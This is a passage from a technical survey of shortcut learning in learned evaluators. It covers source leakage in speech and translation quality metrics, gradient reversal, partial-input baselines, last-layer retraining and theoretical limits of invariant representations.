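These objections weaken the result for production complexity least. For that aspect, dataset labels gave lower error than random labels (0.747 against 0.945) and higher rank correlation (0.969 against 0.958). Dataset labels were also the best choice for complexity in the second evaluator. The source is most informative for this aspect, and a general effect against overfitting would not obviously favour it. It is therefore reasonable to believe that training against dataset identity helped the evaluator rank new generators by complexity, although the unequal values of λ leave some doubt. The study does not establish that the method removed the source from the embedding, or that a source shortcut caused the baseline's errors on the other three aspects.

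A small change in the embedding may have been enough to keep the source from affecting the score. The probe can use any trace of the source, while the scoring head may have depended on one or two prominent directions. Gradient reversal could weaken those directions and leave many fainter traces that the probe can still detect. The method's central idea would then hold, but its aim would change from making the source unreadable to keeping it from affecting the score.

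A related experiment on recognising emotions in speech gives a less favourable result. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) uses embeddings from which a linear probe can distinguish human from synthetic speech 99.8% of the time, but can identify the emotion only 59.9% of the time. The paper trains a classifier on a mixture of human and synthetic speech, with gradient reversal against the identity of the synthesiser or related labels. On speech from synthesisers not in the training data, accuracy was 49.4% without gradient reversal and between 43.9% and 50.2% with it, depending on the labels.

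The same method did help when the synthesisers were familiar and only the combination of synthesiser and dataset was new, raising accuracy from 32.8% to between 41.2% and 51.4%. This is a substantial gain, although the authors treat both results as failures to generalise. One would expect this contrast if gradient reversal suppresses the particular differences between sources in the training data, and a new synthesiser introduces different ones.

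## The case for changing the data and the test

Gradient reversal does not change the ratings, so recognising the source still helps an evaluator predict them. Some researchers therefore think the fault lies in the data and the test rather than in the features. They argue that the network solved the problem it was given, and that the mistake was to pool the data so that the source predicts the rating, and then to measure success on more data of the same kind.

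### Why a learner has no reason to ignore the source

A formal version of this argument comes from Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* It concerns a collection of news articles labelled real or fake, and splits each document d into two parts, d = (s, c). Here s is provenance, the style, formatting and editorial habits that mark the publisher, and c is the content that bears on whether the story is true. A shortcut becomes available when provenance reveals much more about the label y in the benchmark than it does where people will use the model:

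I(s; y) in the benchmark ≫ I(s; y) in use

The mutual information I(s; y) is the average number of bits by which knowing the source s reduces uncertainty about the label y. About 46% of the articles in Verma's cleaned corpus are fake, so the uncertainty about each label is initially almost one bit. Knowing the publisher removes all of that uncertainty, because all the real articles come from one news agency and all the fake ones come from other outlets. Knowing the publisher would not reduce it if every publisher printed the same share of false stories.

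In such a corpus, a rule that detects the publisher and a rule that detects the truth give the same answer for every article. No training objective computed from the corpus can favour one rule over the other, so a network learns whichever is easier to extract. Verma concludes that a larger model or more articles of the same kind cannot help. In this extreme case, the same reasoning is also an argument against adversarial training, because an embedding that hides the publisher would also hide the label.

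Ratings are less extreme. Items from one source usually receive different scores, so an evaluator has something to gain from learning c. But it still pays a price for ignoring s. Under squared error, the best possible score for an item is E[y | s, c], the average rating of all items with the same provenance and the same content. An evaluator that ignores provenance can do no better than E[y | c], and its mean squared error exceeds the minimum by

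E[ (E[y | s, c] − E[y | c])² ]

This is zero only if knowing the source doesn't help predict the rating once the content is known. If listeners in one test rated more harshly than listeners in another, it is above zero even for an evaluator that measures quality perfectly.

### A corpus that a model can solve without reading

Verma's corpus, known as ISOT or "Fake and Real News", contains 21,417 articles from Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Its labels are based on the publisher rather than on ratings of quality, so it illustrates shortcut learning but doesn't show how strongly it affects evaluators. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 out of 1 on the corpus in F1, which combines precision (the share of articles classified as fake that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the model identifies).

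A classifier given only each article's subject field, which holds a label such as "worldnews" or "left-news", reached an F1 of 1.000 because the real and fake articles share no subject labels. A linear model given only titles and bodies scored 0.9935, but the text had leaks too. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. After the subject field, the name "Reuters" and the duplicates were removed, the model still scored 0.9814.

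Changing the test had a larger effect. Verma trained models on articles with certain subject labels and tested them on articles with different ones, using average precision as the main measure. Average precision is calculated by ranking the articles from most to least likely to be fake, noting at each fake article what share of those ranked so far are fake, and averaging these shares. The best linear model fell 5.2 points, from 0.9995 on a random split to 0.9475 on new subjects. However, a test can look stricter than a random split and still miss the shortcut. Splitting the articles by date lowered the same model's score by only 0.3 points, probably because the publishers' house styles barely changed over the period.

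The same model's F1 fell much further, from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Verma traces most of this to a side effect of the split, which reduced the share of fake articles from 46% to 12%. Restoring the original share by resampling brought F1 back to 0.9427. Ranking errors also lower average precision more when fake articles are rare, so Verma goes too far in treating the fall in average precision as free of this effect. AUC does not depend on how common fake articles are, and it fell by only 1.2 points, to 0.9872, so the model did get worse at ranking, but by less than the headline drop.

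The most severe test used a separate collection, LIAR, which contains short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated. Verma reduced the six ratings to real and fake. Models trained on the whole news corpus had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57 on 1,267 of these statements, where guessing gives 0.50. All were less accurate than a rule that labels every statement real. The statements average about 18 words and the news articles about 415, so the failure reflects a new kind of text as well as a new source.

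### What a larger model adds

Verma repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model of about 66 million parameters, to check whether the linear models had relied on style only because counting words cannot represent whether a story is true. On the random split, DistilBERT did better than the best linear model, with an F1 of 0.9993. On new subjects, its average precision fell from 1.0000 to 0.8711, a loss of 12.9 points against the linear model's 5.2, and its AUC fell by 3.5 points against 1.2. Verma infers that the added capacity went into fitting the source of each story more exactly, in which case a higher score on the original benchmark can indicate a worse model.

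This comparison overstates the link to capacity. Across five training runs, DistilBERT's average precision on new subjects had a mean of 0.861 and a standard deviation of 0.057. Every run scored below the best linear model, but the best run reached 0.923, above the 0.902 of logistic regression, another linear model that used the same features. The safer conclusion is that extra capacity did not protect against the shortcut. Provenance already predicted the training labels almost perfectly, so even a model that could represent the content could fit those labels without relying on it.

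Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem either. Developers usually hold back some training data to choose between versions of a model. DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995 on such data, but only 0.2592 on new subjects. Much of the drop came from a badly placed threshold. The best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.80, but a developer could not have found it without labels from the new subjects. Someone who tunes an evaluator on held-back items from familiar datasets faces much the same problem.

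### Metrics that never see the translation

For evaluators, the closest equivalent of Verma's subject-only classifier is a partial-input baseline, a model that lacks some of the information the task requires. If it scores well, the test is at least partly measuring something else. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to datasets of questions about images, whose makers reported how well a model could do from the question alone. Researchers later applied it to natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Classifiers given only the second sentence did far better than always choosing the most common label.

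Perrella and colleagues built three "sentinel metrics", including the blind translation metric described earlier. One receives only the original sentence, another only a human reference translation, and the third only the translation being scored. Each adds a small network to XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and is trained to minimise squared error against WMT's human scores from 2017 to 2022. The translation-only metric can assess fluency but not whether the meaning is right.

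Length is one clue to how hard a sentence is to translate, and Perrella and colleagues suggest the number of names in it as another. If translation systems make more mistakes on sentences with many names, a metric that marks down every text full of names will tend to agree with human raters, although the names do not make any translation worse. The covariance between metric scores m and human scores h, which determines the sign of the correlation and much of its size, has two parts:

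Cov(m, h) = average covariance within sentences + covariance between sentence averages

For the sentence-only metric the within-sentence part is exactly zero, so all of its pooled correlation comes from the sentence averages.

That correlation also gives a minimum for the share of variance in human scores that such a metric can use. The formula √(B/(B + W)) from the two-source example is the highest correlation possible for any score that depends only on the sentence. The sentence-only metric reached 0.540 on the Chinese-to-English data from WMT 2023, so at least 0.540² ≈ 29% of the variance there lies between sentences. Its pooled correlations of 0.469 for English to German and 0.334 for Hebrew to English give minimums of 22% and 11%. The true shares may be higher, because the sentinels were trained on earlier years' data and can use only patterns that persist across years.

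Brown and colleagues recommend a stricter check that would also find patterns peculiar to one test set. They split the test set into five parts, train a partial-input model on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every item has a score. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about objects and distances in videos, this training raised a text-only model's score by 17.9 points. On MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images, it lowered the score by 0.7 points. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, which suggests that it drew on general knowledge rather than patterns in the test. The same procedure would work on human scores, although these benchmarks have right answers instead of ratings.

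### How grouping removes the credit

A simple remedy is to use the within-source correlation, with each original sentence as a source. Researchers can also group translations by the system that produced them. In effect, a translation has two sources, its sentence and its system, and grouping by one of them removes only the credit for recognising that one. Perrella and colleagues report Pearson correlations for all three calculations. On the Chinese-to-English data they were:

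| Metric | Pooled | Grouped by sentence | Grouped by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.561 |
| Reference only | 0.506 | 0.000 | 0.525 |
| Translation only | 0.580 | 0.201 | 0.578 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 | 0.610 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 | 0.345 |
| chrF | 0.063 | 0.263 | 0.020 |

Grouping by sentence removes all of the correlation for the two metrics that never see the translation, and about two thirds of it for the translation-only metric. Grouping by system slightly raises the sentence-only metric's correlation, because it removes differences between systems that this metric could not have predicted. The pattern holds in the other two language pairs, where the sentence-only metric's correlation when grouped by system is 0.502 for English to German and 0.336 for Hebrew to English.

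chrF moves the other way. It counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference and has never been trained on human scores. Its pooled correlation is close to zero, yet within sentences it does better than the translation-only metric. A pooled comparison therefore favours trained metrics in particular, since only they have had a chance to learn which sentences get low scores. But the best trained metrics have learned more than that. XCOMET-Ensemble, which had the highest pooled correlation, was also among the best within sentences.

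XCOMET-Ensemble seems to mark down long translations. It almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation of over 400 characters, although human annotators rated many of these as perfect or nearly perfect. GEMBA-MQM, which is not trained on human scores, gave its top score to several translations of more than 1,200 characters. Longer translations contain more errors on average, so a metric that often misses errors will reduce its squared error by scoring every long translation a little below perfect. This pattern is what one would expect if the training objective is the problem.

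### What a fairer test gives up

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* explains why blind metrics score so well on the pooled correlation. Pearson correlation is the same whether it is calculated from the scores or from the differences between all pairs of scores. The WMT 2024 data has 21 to 26 systems and 722 to 998 sentences per language pair, so only about one pair in a thousand consists of two translations of the same sentence. In the other pairs, a difference in sentence difficulty can be mistaken for a difference in translation quality. The paper also adds a random amount to all the scores for each sentence, which leaves the ranking within sentences unchanged. Of the four measures it compares, only the pooled correlation gets worse.

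Grouping by sentence also has drawbacks. It doesn't compare scores across sentences, which a developer needs to do to flag bad translations in a large collection. Each correlation also uses very few scores, one per system. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a trivial slip, that slip determines the sentence's correlation.

*Ties Matter* shows that a metric's reported correlation can also rise when the metric becomes less informative. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the correlation for that sentence is undefined, and in practice researchers leave the sentence out of the average. Rounding the scores of a strong metric, Metric-X, into a few coarse bands created many such ties, especially where the translations were hard to separate. These difficult sentences dropped out of the average, and the reported correlation rose by a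 wide margin.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes a compromise called pairwise difference Pearson, which pools the score differences between translations of the same sentence over all sentences and calculates one correlation. On the 2024 English-to-German data, the sentence-only metric ranks 13th of 26 on the pooled measure but scores zero on the new one. The translation-only metric ranks 10th when scores are pooled, 11th when they are grouped by sentence and 16th on the new measure. A low rank for sentinels does not prove that a measure is sound, but the new one also ranked two additional sets of human ratings above every automatic metric on the 2023 English-to-German data. A ranking-based measure that WMT has used put those sets fifth and eighth.

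Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, consider metrics used to supplement human ratings when deciding which of two systems is better. For each pair of systems, they calculate the difference between the two systems' scores on every sentence, using both the human ratings and the metric. They square the correlation between the human and metric differences and average it over all pairs. When there are many more unrated sentences than rated ones, this average approximates the share of human ratings that the metric can save. A value of 0.4 means that about 40% fewer rated sentences would give an equally precise comparison.

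Neither kind of source bonus raises a metric's score on this measure. A bonus for the sentence cancels in each difference, as a bonus for the prompt does in a reward model. A bonus for the system adds the same amount to every difference for that pair of systems, and adding a constant does not change a correlation. However, the result is not a measure of agreement, because squaring removes the sign, so a metric that consistently prefers the worse translation scores as high as one that consistently prefers the better. Such a metric still reduces the number of human ratings needed, because the human scores show that its preferences are reversed and the calculation corrects for this.

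### Earlier metrics that tracked copying and length

Researchers had already found that crude features could compete with trained metrics in other tasks. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied metrics that score summaries and chatbot replies without a human-written reference. They call a feature spurious if it correlates with human scores in the evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. For summaries, their main example is density, the average length of the passages copied from the article. Copied text is usually accurate, but an inaccurate summary can have the same density as an accurate one.

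Two trained metrics for the accuracy of summaries, FactCC and DAE, correlated more strongly with density than with human scores. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human scores, and DAE's was 0.76 and 0.38. Density alone predicted the human scores about as well as DAE did. For chatbot replies, the crude features were length and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. On one dataset, a combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than any of the three trained metrics tested, even though it ignored the conversation that the reply was answering.

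These correlations do not show that the metrics depended on density, since a good metric would also correlate with it if copying really makes summaries more accurate. Durmus and colleagues' comparison of 16 summarisation systems is better evidence. Across all pairs of systems, DAE matched human judgements of which was more accurate for 80.4% of pairs, and density did so for 81.0%. Among only the systems that people had rated as highly accurate even though they copied little, the figures fell to 37.9% for DAE and 40.5% for density. Close human scores would make these pairs hard to rank, but difficulty alone should lead to about 50%, so the metrics seem to have systematically ranked the wrong system higher.

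Choosing a more demanding set of systems exposed this failure, but Durmus and colleagues tested a remedy that changed the features. They trained a network on FactCC's data with gradient reversal against density. Compared with the same network without gradient reversal, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 59.2% on the difficult pairs and from 77.9% to 85.3% on all pairs. This counts against the claim that only new data or a new test can help. But the case was favourable because the shortcut was a single property that the researchers had already identified and could measure exactly. FactCC's training data also consists of artificially altered sentences, not human ratings.

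### What cleaning leaves behind

Most shortcuts are harder to isolate than density. After removing the three leaks from the news corpus, Verma deleted the words on which the linear model relied most. Removing the top 100 lowered F1 from 0.9814 to 0.9600, and removing the top 1,000 still left it at 0.9263. The model had treated "said" and the names of weekdays as signs of real news, and "video" and "featured image" as signs of fake news. These words reflect the writing habits of a news agency and of web publishers, which run through the whole text. Training on just 543 articles, 2% of the training set, gave an F1 of 0.9334. Verma concludes that filtering out words cannot produce a clean version of the corpus.

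Removing whole items is also only a partial solution. Brown and colleagues wrote filters to find the questions in VSI-Bench that a model could most easily answer from the text, and removed 54% of the benchmark. A model trained on similar questions then scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7 on the full benchmark. Its score with the video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between the two widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, which suggests the filters worked as intended. But training on similar questions still raised the model's score without the video by 11.7 points on the remaining questions, so much of the shortcut was still there.

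The alternative is to collect data in which the source does not predict the label. For news, Verma suggests retracted or corrected articles from a single outlet, or pairs of true and false stories from the same outlet on the same topic. Translation data already has something similar because many systems translate each sentence, which makes it possible to group the data by sentence. Separate listening tests rarely allow such comparisons unless they share recordings.

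Even well-designed data cannot always separate an item's source from its quality, because a rating may depend on the same features that reveal the source. For example, the hum of a cheap microphone identifies a dataset and also makes its recordings worse. Style is also part of what people rate in a translation or a chatbot's answer, although a publisher's house style does not affect whether a story is true.

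## The case that encoding the source is not in itself a fault

If a microphone's hum both identifies a dataset and makes its recordings worse, an evaluator that discards all information about the dataset also discards some information about quality. Some researchers therefore see no fault in an embedding that encodes the source. They see a fault only if the scoring head gives the source more weight than its relationship to quality justifies, and they would fix that by correcting the head.

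With a linear head, score(x) = w · e(x) + b, the distinction is simple. Suppose that moving an embedding in some direction d changes only the item's apparent source. If w · d = 0, the score does not depend on the source, however easily a probe can read it from the embedding. To repair an evaluator that fails this condition, a developer would need to change only w, which may have a thousand entries, and could leave the encoder's millions of weights alone. (Whether a given evaluator meets the condition takes a separate test, because a probe examines only e(x).)

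### Networks that learned more than they used

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on a shortcut have also learned the intended features. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird's habitat in 95% of the training pictures. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handles worst.

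When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background improved from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but gave too much weight to the background when classifying the original pictures.

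All of them started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may explain part of the result. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new classifier fitted to the embeddings could identify the lower picture almost as well as a network trained without the digit. When the digit always matched the label, the new classifier still worked for lower pictures of digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues had examined only their own networks' predictions, so the two results are compatible.

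Kirichenko and colleagues turned this finding into a repair method, last-layer retraining:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Collect a small set of held-out items with equal numbers from every group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new last layer to the embeddings of these items.

They tried it on four datasets, with these accuracies in per cent:

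| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a religion, race or gender | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

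Some drop in the average is expected, because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. Group DRO trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group. Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO on three of the datasets and 3 points worse on MultiNLI, but it needs group labels only for the small held-out set, while group DRO needs one for every training item.

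In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the last layers of networks trained with ordinary methods and with specialised ones such as group DRO. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% before refitting and group DRO scored 90.6%. After refitting, they scored 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all six datasets, the specialised methods gained at most 1 or 2 points over ordinary training once every network's last layer had been refitted. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that these methods had mostly improved the weights on the features and had barely improved the features themselves. They did not test gradient reversal, but their results are a reason to try refitting an evaluator's last layer before changing its encoder.

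Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a similar test with new sources. They trained image classifiers on several sources, froze the encoder, and refitted the head on labelled images from those sources and one the encoder had never seen. On other images from the new source, accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points above the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a network trained end to end with access to that source. Refitting the head did not work reliably on the encoder before it was trained on the original sources, so the useful features had come from that training. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their procedure "cheating", because in practice a developer would not have labels from the new source. Their experiment shows that a good head exists, but not how to find it without those labels.

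### What a refitted head needs

Later work suggests that the method's success depends less on the network than on the data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that refitting the last layer helps even when the held-out items have the same imbalance as the training data. They varied the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the larger ones, separately for training and refitting. Refitting produced significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. A last layer refitted on more data with the same link between source and rating would therefore probably relearn the shortcut.

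The encoder can also mix the two kinds of feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the harmless lesions, but none of the cancerous ones, had a coloured patch on the skin nearby. Among lesions without a patch, refitting raised accuracy on cancerous ones from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on harmless ones from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture activated individual units of the embedding, though they caution that such maps may be inaccurate. Some units responded only to the lesion or only to the patch, but others responded to the lesion until a patch appeared and then switched to the patch. A new weight on such a unit strengthens or weakens both responses together.

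Their study also shows that balanced data can be hard to find. The collection had no cancerous lesions with patches, so they pasted patches onto 60 pictures for refitting and 479 for testing. The pasted patches may have been poor substitutes for real ones. Before refitting, the network did no worse on cancerous lesions with a pasted patch (65.0%) than on those without one (64.4%), but it should have done much worse if it associated patches with harmless lesions.

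All these experiments used classifiers. Balancing the data is harder for an evaluator trained on ratings, because the items from each source would need the same distribution of ratings. In the earlier example, sources A and B have average ratings of 2 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the ratings follow bell curves, a developer who matched the two distributions could keep only about 46 of every 1,000 items from each source, most of them rated close to 3. Matching would not help if the gap arose because A's raters were stricter. An item rated 3 in A would then be better than one rated 3 in B, and a head fitted to the matched items would still need the source to predict both ratings.

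### What it costs to ignore a real difference

Now suppose that the items in B really are better, just as music really is more complex than speech. If the embeddings have the same distribution in both sources, so do the scores, and both sources get the same average score m. Within a source, the mean squared error is at least the squared gap between the average score and the average rating. With equal numbers of items from A and B, this gives

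mean squared error ≥ ((m − 2)² + (m − 4)²) / 2 = (m − 3)² + 1

The right-hand side has a minimum of 1, at m = 3. This is exactly the error of the earlier model that ranked the items within each source perfectly but gave both sources an average of 3.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version. If the embedding does not help predict the source, the mean squared error is at least ρ² · Var(y), where Var(y) is the variance of the ratings and ρ is their correlation with the source label. In the example, ρ² is 0.8 and the variance is 1.25, so the bound is again 1.

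Their formula also covers embeddings that lack only part of the source information. If the embedding can still explain a tenth of the variance in the source label, the minimum error in the example falls from 1 to about 0.63. Removing that last tenth therefore accounts for more than a third of the total error. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) reaches a matching conclusion for groups of people. If the groups' true values differ, a predictor that satisfies statistical parity has to be wrong about at least one group.

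A head that ignores the source can also discard real differences in quality between sources, even if the encoder preserves them. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a head that rescales each source's embeddings to a common spread, then learns weights that prevent a source's average embedding from affecting the prediction. For ratings, this would remove the gap between sources A and B, whether or not it reflected a real difference in quality.

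### The general lower bound

The best-known result of this kind concerns classifiers. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, consider two sources whose items have labels of 0 or 1, such as "bad" and "good". They prove that

error_A + error_B ≥ ½ · (d_labels − d_embeddings)²

whenever d_labels is at least as large as d_embeddings. The terms are as follows:

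- error_A and error_B are the shares of items in A and in B that the classifier gets wrong. It uses the same encoder and the same head for both sources.
- d_labels is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the labels in A and the labels in B. It depends only on how common each label is in each source.
- d_embeddings is the same distance between the embeddings of items from A and those of items from B. It is 0 when the embeddings have identical distributions, which is the goal of domain-adversarial training.

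To calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between distributions P and Q, let M be their average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M is the sum of P(y) · log₂(P(y)/M(y)) over all values y. The distance is the square root of the mean of two divergences, P from M and Q from M. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

For example, if 10% of the items in A and 90% of those in B are good, d_labels is about 0.73. With identical embeddings, the theorem implies that the two error rates add up to at least 0.27. In fact they add up to at least 0.8, because the classifier must label the same share p of items good in both sources, and so gets at least |p − 0.1| of A and |0.9 − p| of B wrong. The theorem is still useful because it also applies when the embeddings are only partly alike.

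Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not the tightest possible, and give an example in which it is 0 but the errors on the two sources add up to 1. The items in A are numbers from −1 to 0, and those above −½ are good. The items in B are numbers from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ are good. A single rule, "good between −½ and 1½", classifies everything correctly. An encoder that adds 1 to the items in A and subtracts 1 from those in B makes the sources indistinguishable, since both then fill the range from 0 to 1. But the good items are now the upper half of A and the lower half of B, so any rule that is right about a number in one source is wrong about it in the other. Half the items in each source are good, so the example shows that aligning the embeddings can do harm even when the sources have equal average quality.

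They also trained digit classifiers with gradient reversal on pairs of datasets with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the training dataset kept improving. The theory predicts such a decline, but ordinary overfitting could also cause one.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that learn invariant embeddings while minimising training error "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which sets a minimum error but does not show that every step towards invariance raises the error. An evaluator with an error far above the minimum can still improve, as the audio evaluator trained against dataset labels did on complexity.

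The bounds also measure error against human labels. If the ratings in B are higher only because its raters were lenient, an evaluator that gives both sources an average of 3 may be right about quality, and its "error" of 1 comes from the raters. The argument therefore justifies encoding the source only where quality really differs. Even there, an evaluator that can detect the instruments does not have to recognise the dataset. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future methods align items with the same label across sources, instead of aligning all items. Such a method could keep a real difference in average quality, but it would need comparable labels in every source.

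### Telling the model its source

If raters in different studies use the scale differently, an evaluator must take the study into account to learn from all their ratings. Several speech-quality predictors therefore receive the source as an input during training. *UTMOS* combines the features of each recording with one label for the dataset and another for the individual listener, and learns to predict that listener's rating. The training data also includes an artificial "mean listener", whose ratings are the averages over all the listeners. *UTMOS* uses the mean listener's label when it rates a new recording.

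Labels for listeners correct for people who are generally strict or generous. As Pieper and Voran point out, they cannot correct for the larger effect of what else a listening test included. Pieper and Voran's own system, AlignNet, deals with whole datasets and consists of two networks:

- An audio network listens to the recording and produces an intermediate score. It does not receive the dataset label.
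- A much smaller network, the Aligner, receives this score and the dataset label, and converts the score to the scale of that dataset.

For example, if one recording received a 1.8 in one test and a 4.5 in another, the audio network can give it a single intermediate score, which the Aligner can convert to 1.8 for the first test and 4.5 for the second. One dataset serves as the reference, and its scores pass through the Aligner unchanged, which ties the intermediate scores to that dataset's scale. Pieper and Voran first train the audio network on the reference dataset alone. They then add the other datasets, but update only the Aligner during the first pass through the data. The Aligner has about 1,100 parameters, compared with 1.2 million in the audio network.

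They compared AlignNet with simpler methods on nine small and four large datasets. One alternative was the bias-aware loss, which estimates an offset and a slope for each dataset after every pass through the data and adjusts the training loss accordingly. The correlations with human ratings on held-out recordings from the same datasets were:

| Training method | Nine small datasets, average within dataset | Nine small datasets, pooled | Four large datasets, average within dataset | Four large datasets, pooled |
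|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets together | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Bias-aware loss | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Pretraining on the reference dataset | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pretraining and Aligner | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The within-dataset averages are the better evidence, because the dataset label alone can raise the pooled correlation. The Aligner mostly stretches or shifts a dataset's scores and hardly changes their order, so the rise from 0.76 to 0.81 probably means that the audio network itself learned more about quality. On the large datasets, however, nearly all the improvement comes from pretraining rather than the Aligner.

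*PLCMOS* (2023) gives similarly mixed evidence. It describes a model for predicting how people rate software that fills the gaps left by lost data in voice calls. Removing the model's ID input and training it on average ratings instead of individual votes worsened most measures of its performance, but it ranked the systems about as well as before.

### Scores for a source without a label

A recording from a new source has no dataset label, and nobody knows the offset of that source's rating scale. AlignNet can avoid the problem by reporting scores on the scale of the reference dataset. *Unseen but not Unknown* tests this approach on nine datasets not used in training. Adding an Aligner during training significantly raised the correlation with human ratings on eight of the nine for a small predictor called NISQA, and on five of the nine for one built on the speech model Wav2Vec 2.0. A model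 can thus benefit from source labels in training without needing them afterwards. But correlation ignores any constant offset, so although these results show that the model orders the recordings in a new dataset better, they don't show that its scores are on the same scale as the new listeners' ratings.

The choice of reference also matters. In *MOS-Bench*, Huang and colleagues note that the original AlignNet experiments used a dataset of simulated telephone faults as the reference, which is a poor match for synthetic voices. They propose storing the features of each training recording with its dataset label, then giving a new recording the label stored with similar features. This method works only if the features reveal the source, so adversarial training that hid the source would disable it. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) instead compared predictions made with different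 dataset labels to see which dataset was closest to a new listening test. This comparison requires ratings from the new test.

A more basic problem is that, even with familiar datasets, the ratings alone don't determine what each network learns. If the ratings in B are two points higher than those in A, the Aligner can add two points for B, or the audio network can learn that recordings like those in B are better. Both fit the ratings equally well. Pieper and Voran use pretraining and the temporary freeze to keep the networks to their separate tasks, but these steps provide no evidence about why the ratings differ. If the difference reflects quality but the Aligner accounts for it, B's recordings will score two points too low on the reference scale.

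Looking up similar recordings does not solve this either, because a developer cannot tell from the sound of a recording what else the listeners heard that day. To find out, the developer still needs recordings that appear in both the new test and a familiar one.

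## What t-SNE and UMAP plots can show

Researchers often plot an evaluator's embeddings in two dimensions to check whether they reveal an item's source. The usual methods are UMAP, which Huang and colleagues used, and the older t-SNE. Both keep neighbours together but lose most other information about distance.

### How t-SNE makes a map

The name stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) begin by turning distances into probabilities. They centre a bell curve on each item's embedding x_i and give every other item j a probability that falls with its distance:

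p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The sum runs over all items k other than i. The user sets one perplexity for all items, and the program finds the width σ_i that gives each item i that perplexity. Perplexity is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the item's probabilities in bits, and it measures the effective number of neighbours. An item with exactly 30 neighbours, all equally probable, has a perplexity of 30. Typical settings are between 5 and 50. Items in dense regions get narrow curves, and items in sparse regions get wide ones.

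The program then combines the two directions, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n items, and scatters the items at random near the centre of a plane. For items at positions y_i and y_j in the plane, it measures similarity with a Student-t curve, which falls off more slowly than a bell curve:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

Finally, it moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

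KL = Σ p_ij · log(p_ij / q_ij)

Two points attract each other when p_ij is larger than q_ij and repel each other when it is smaller.

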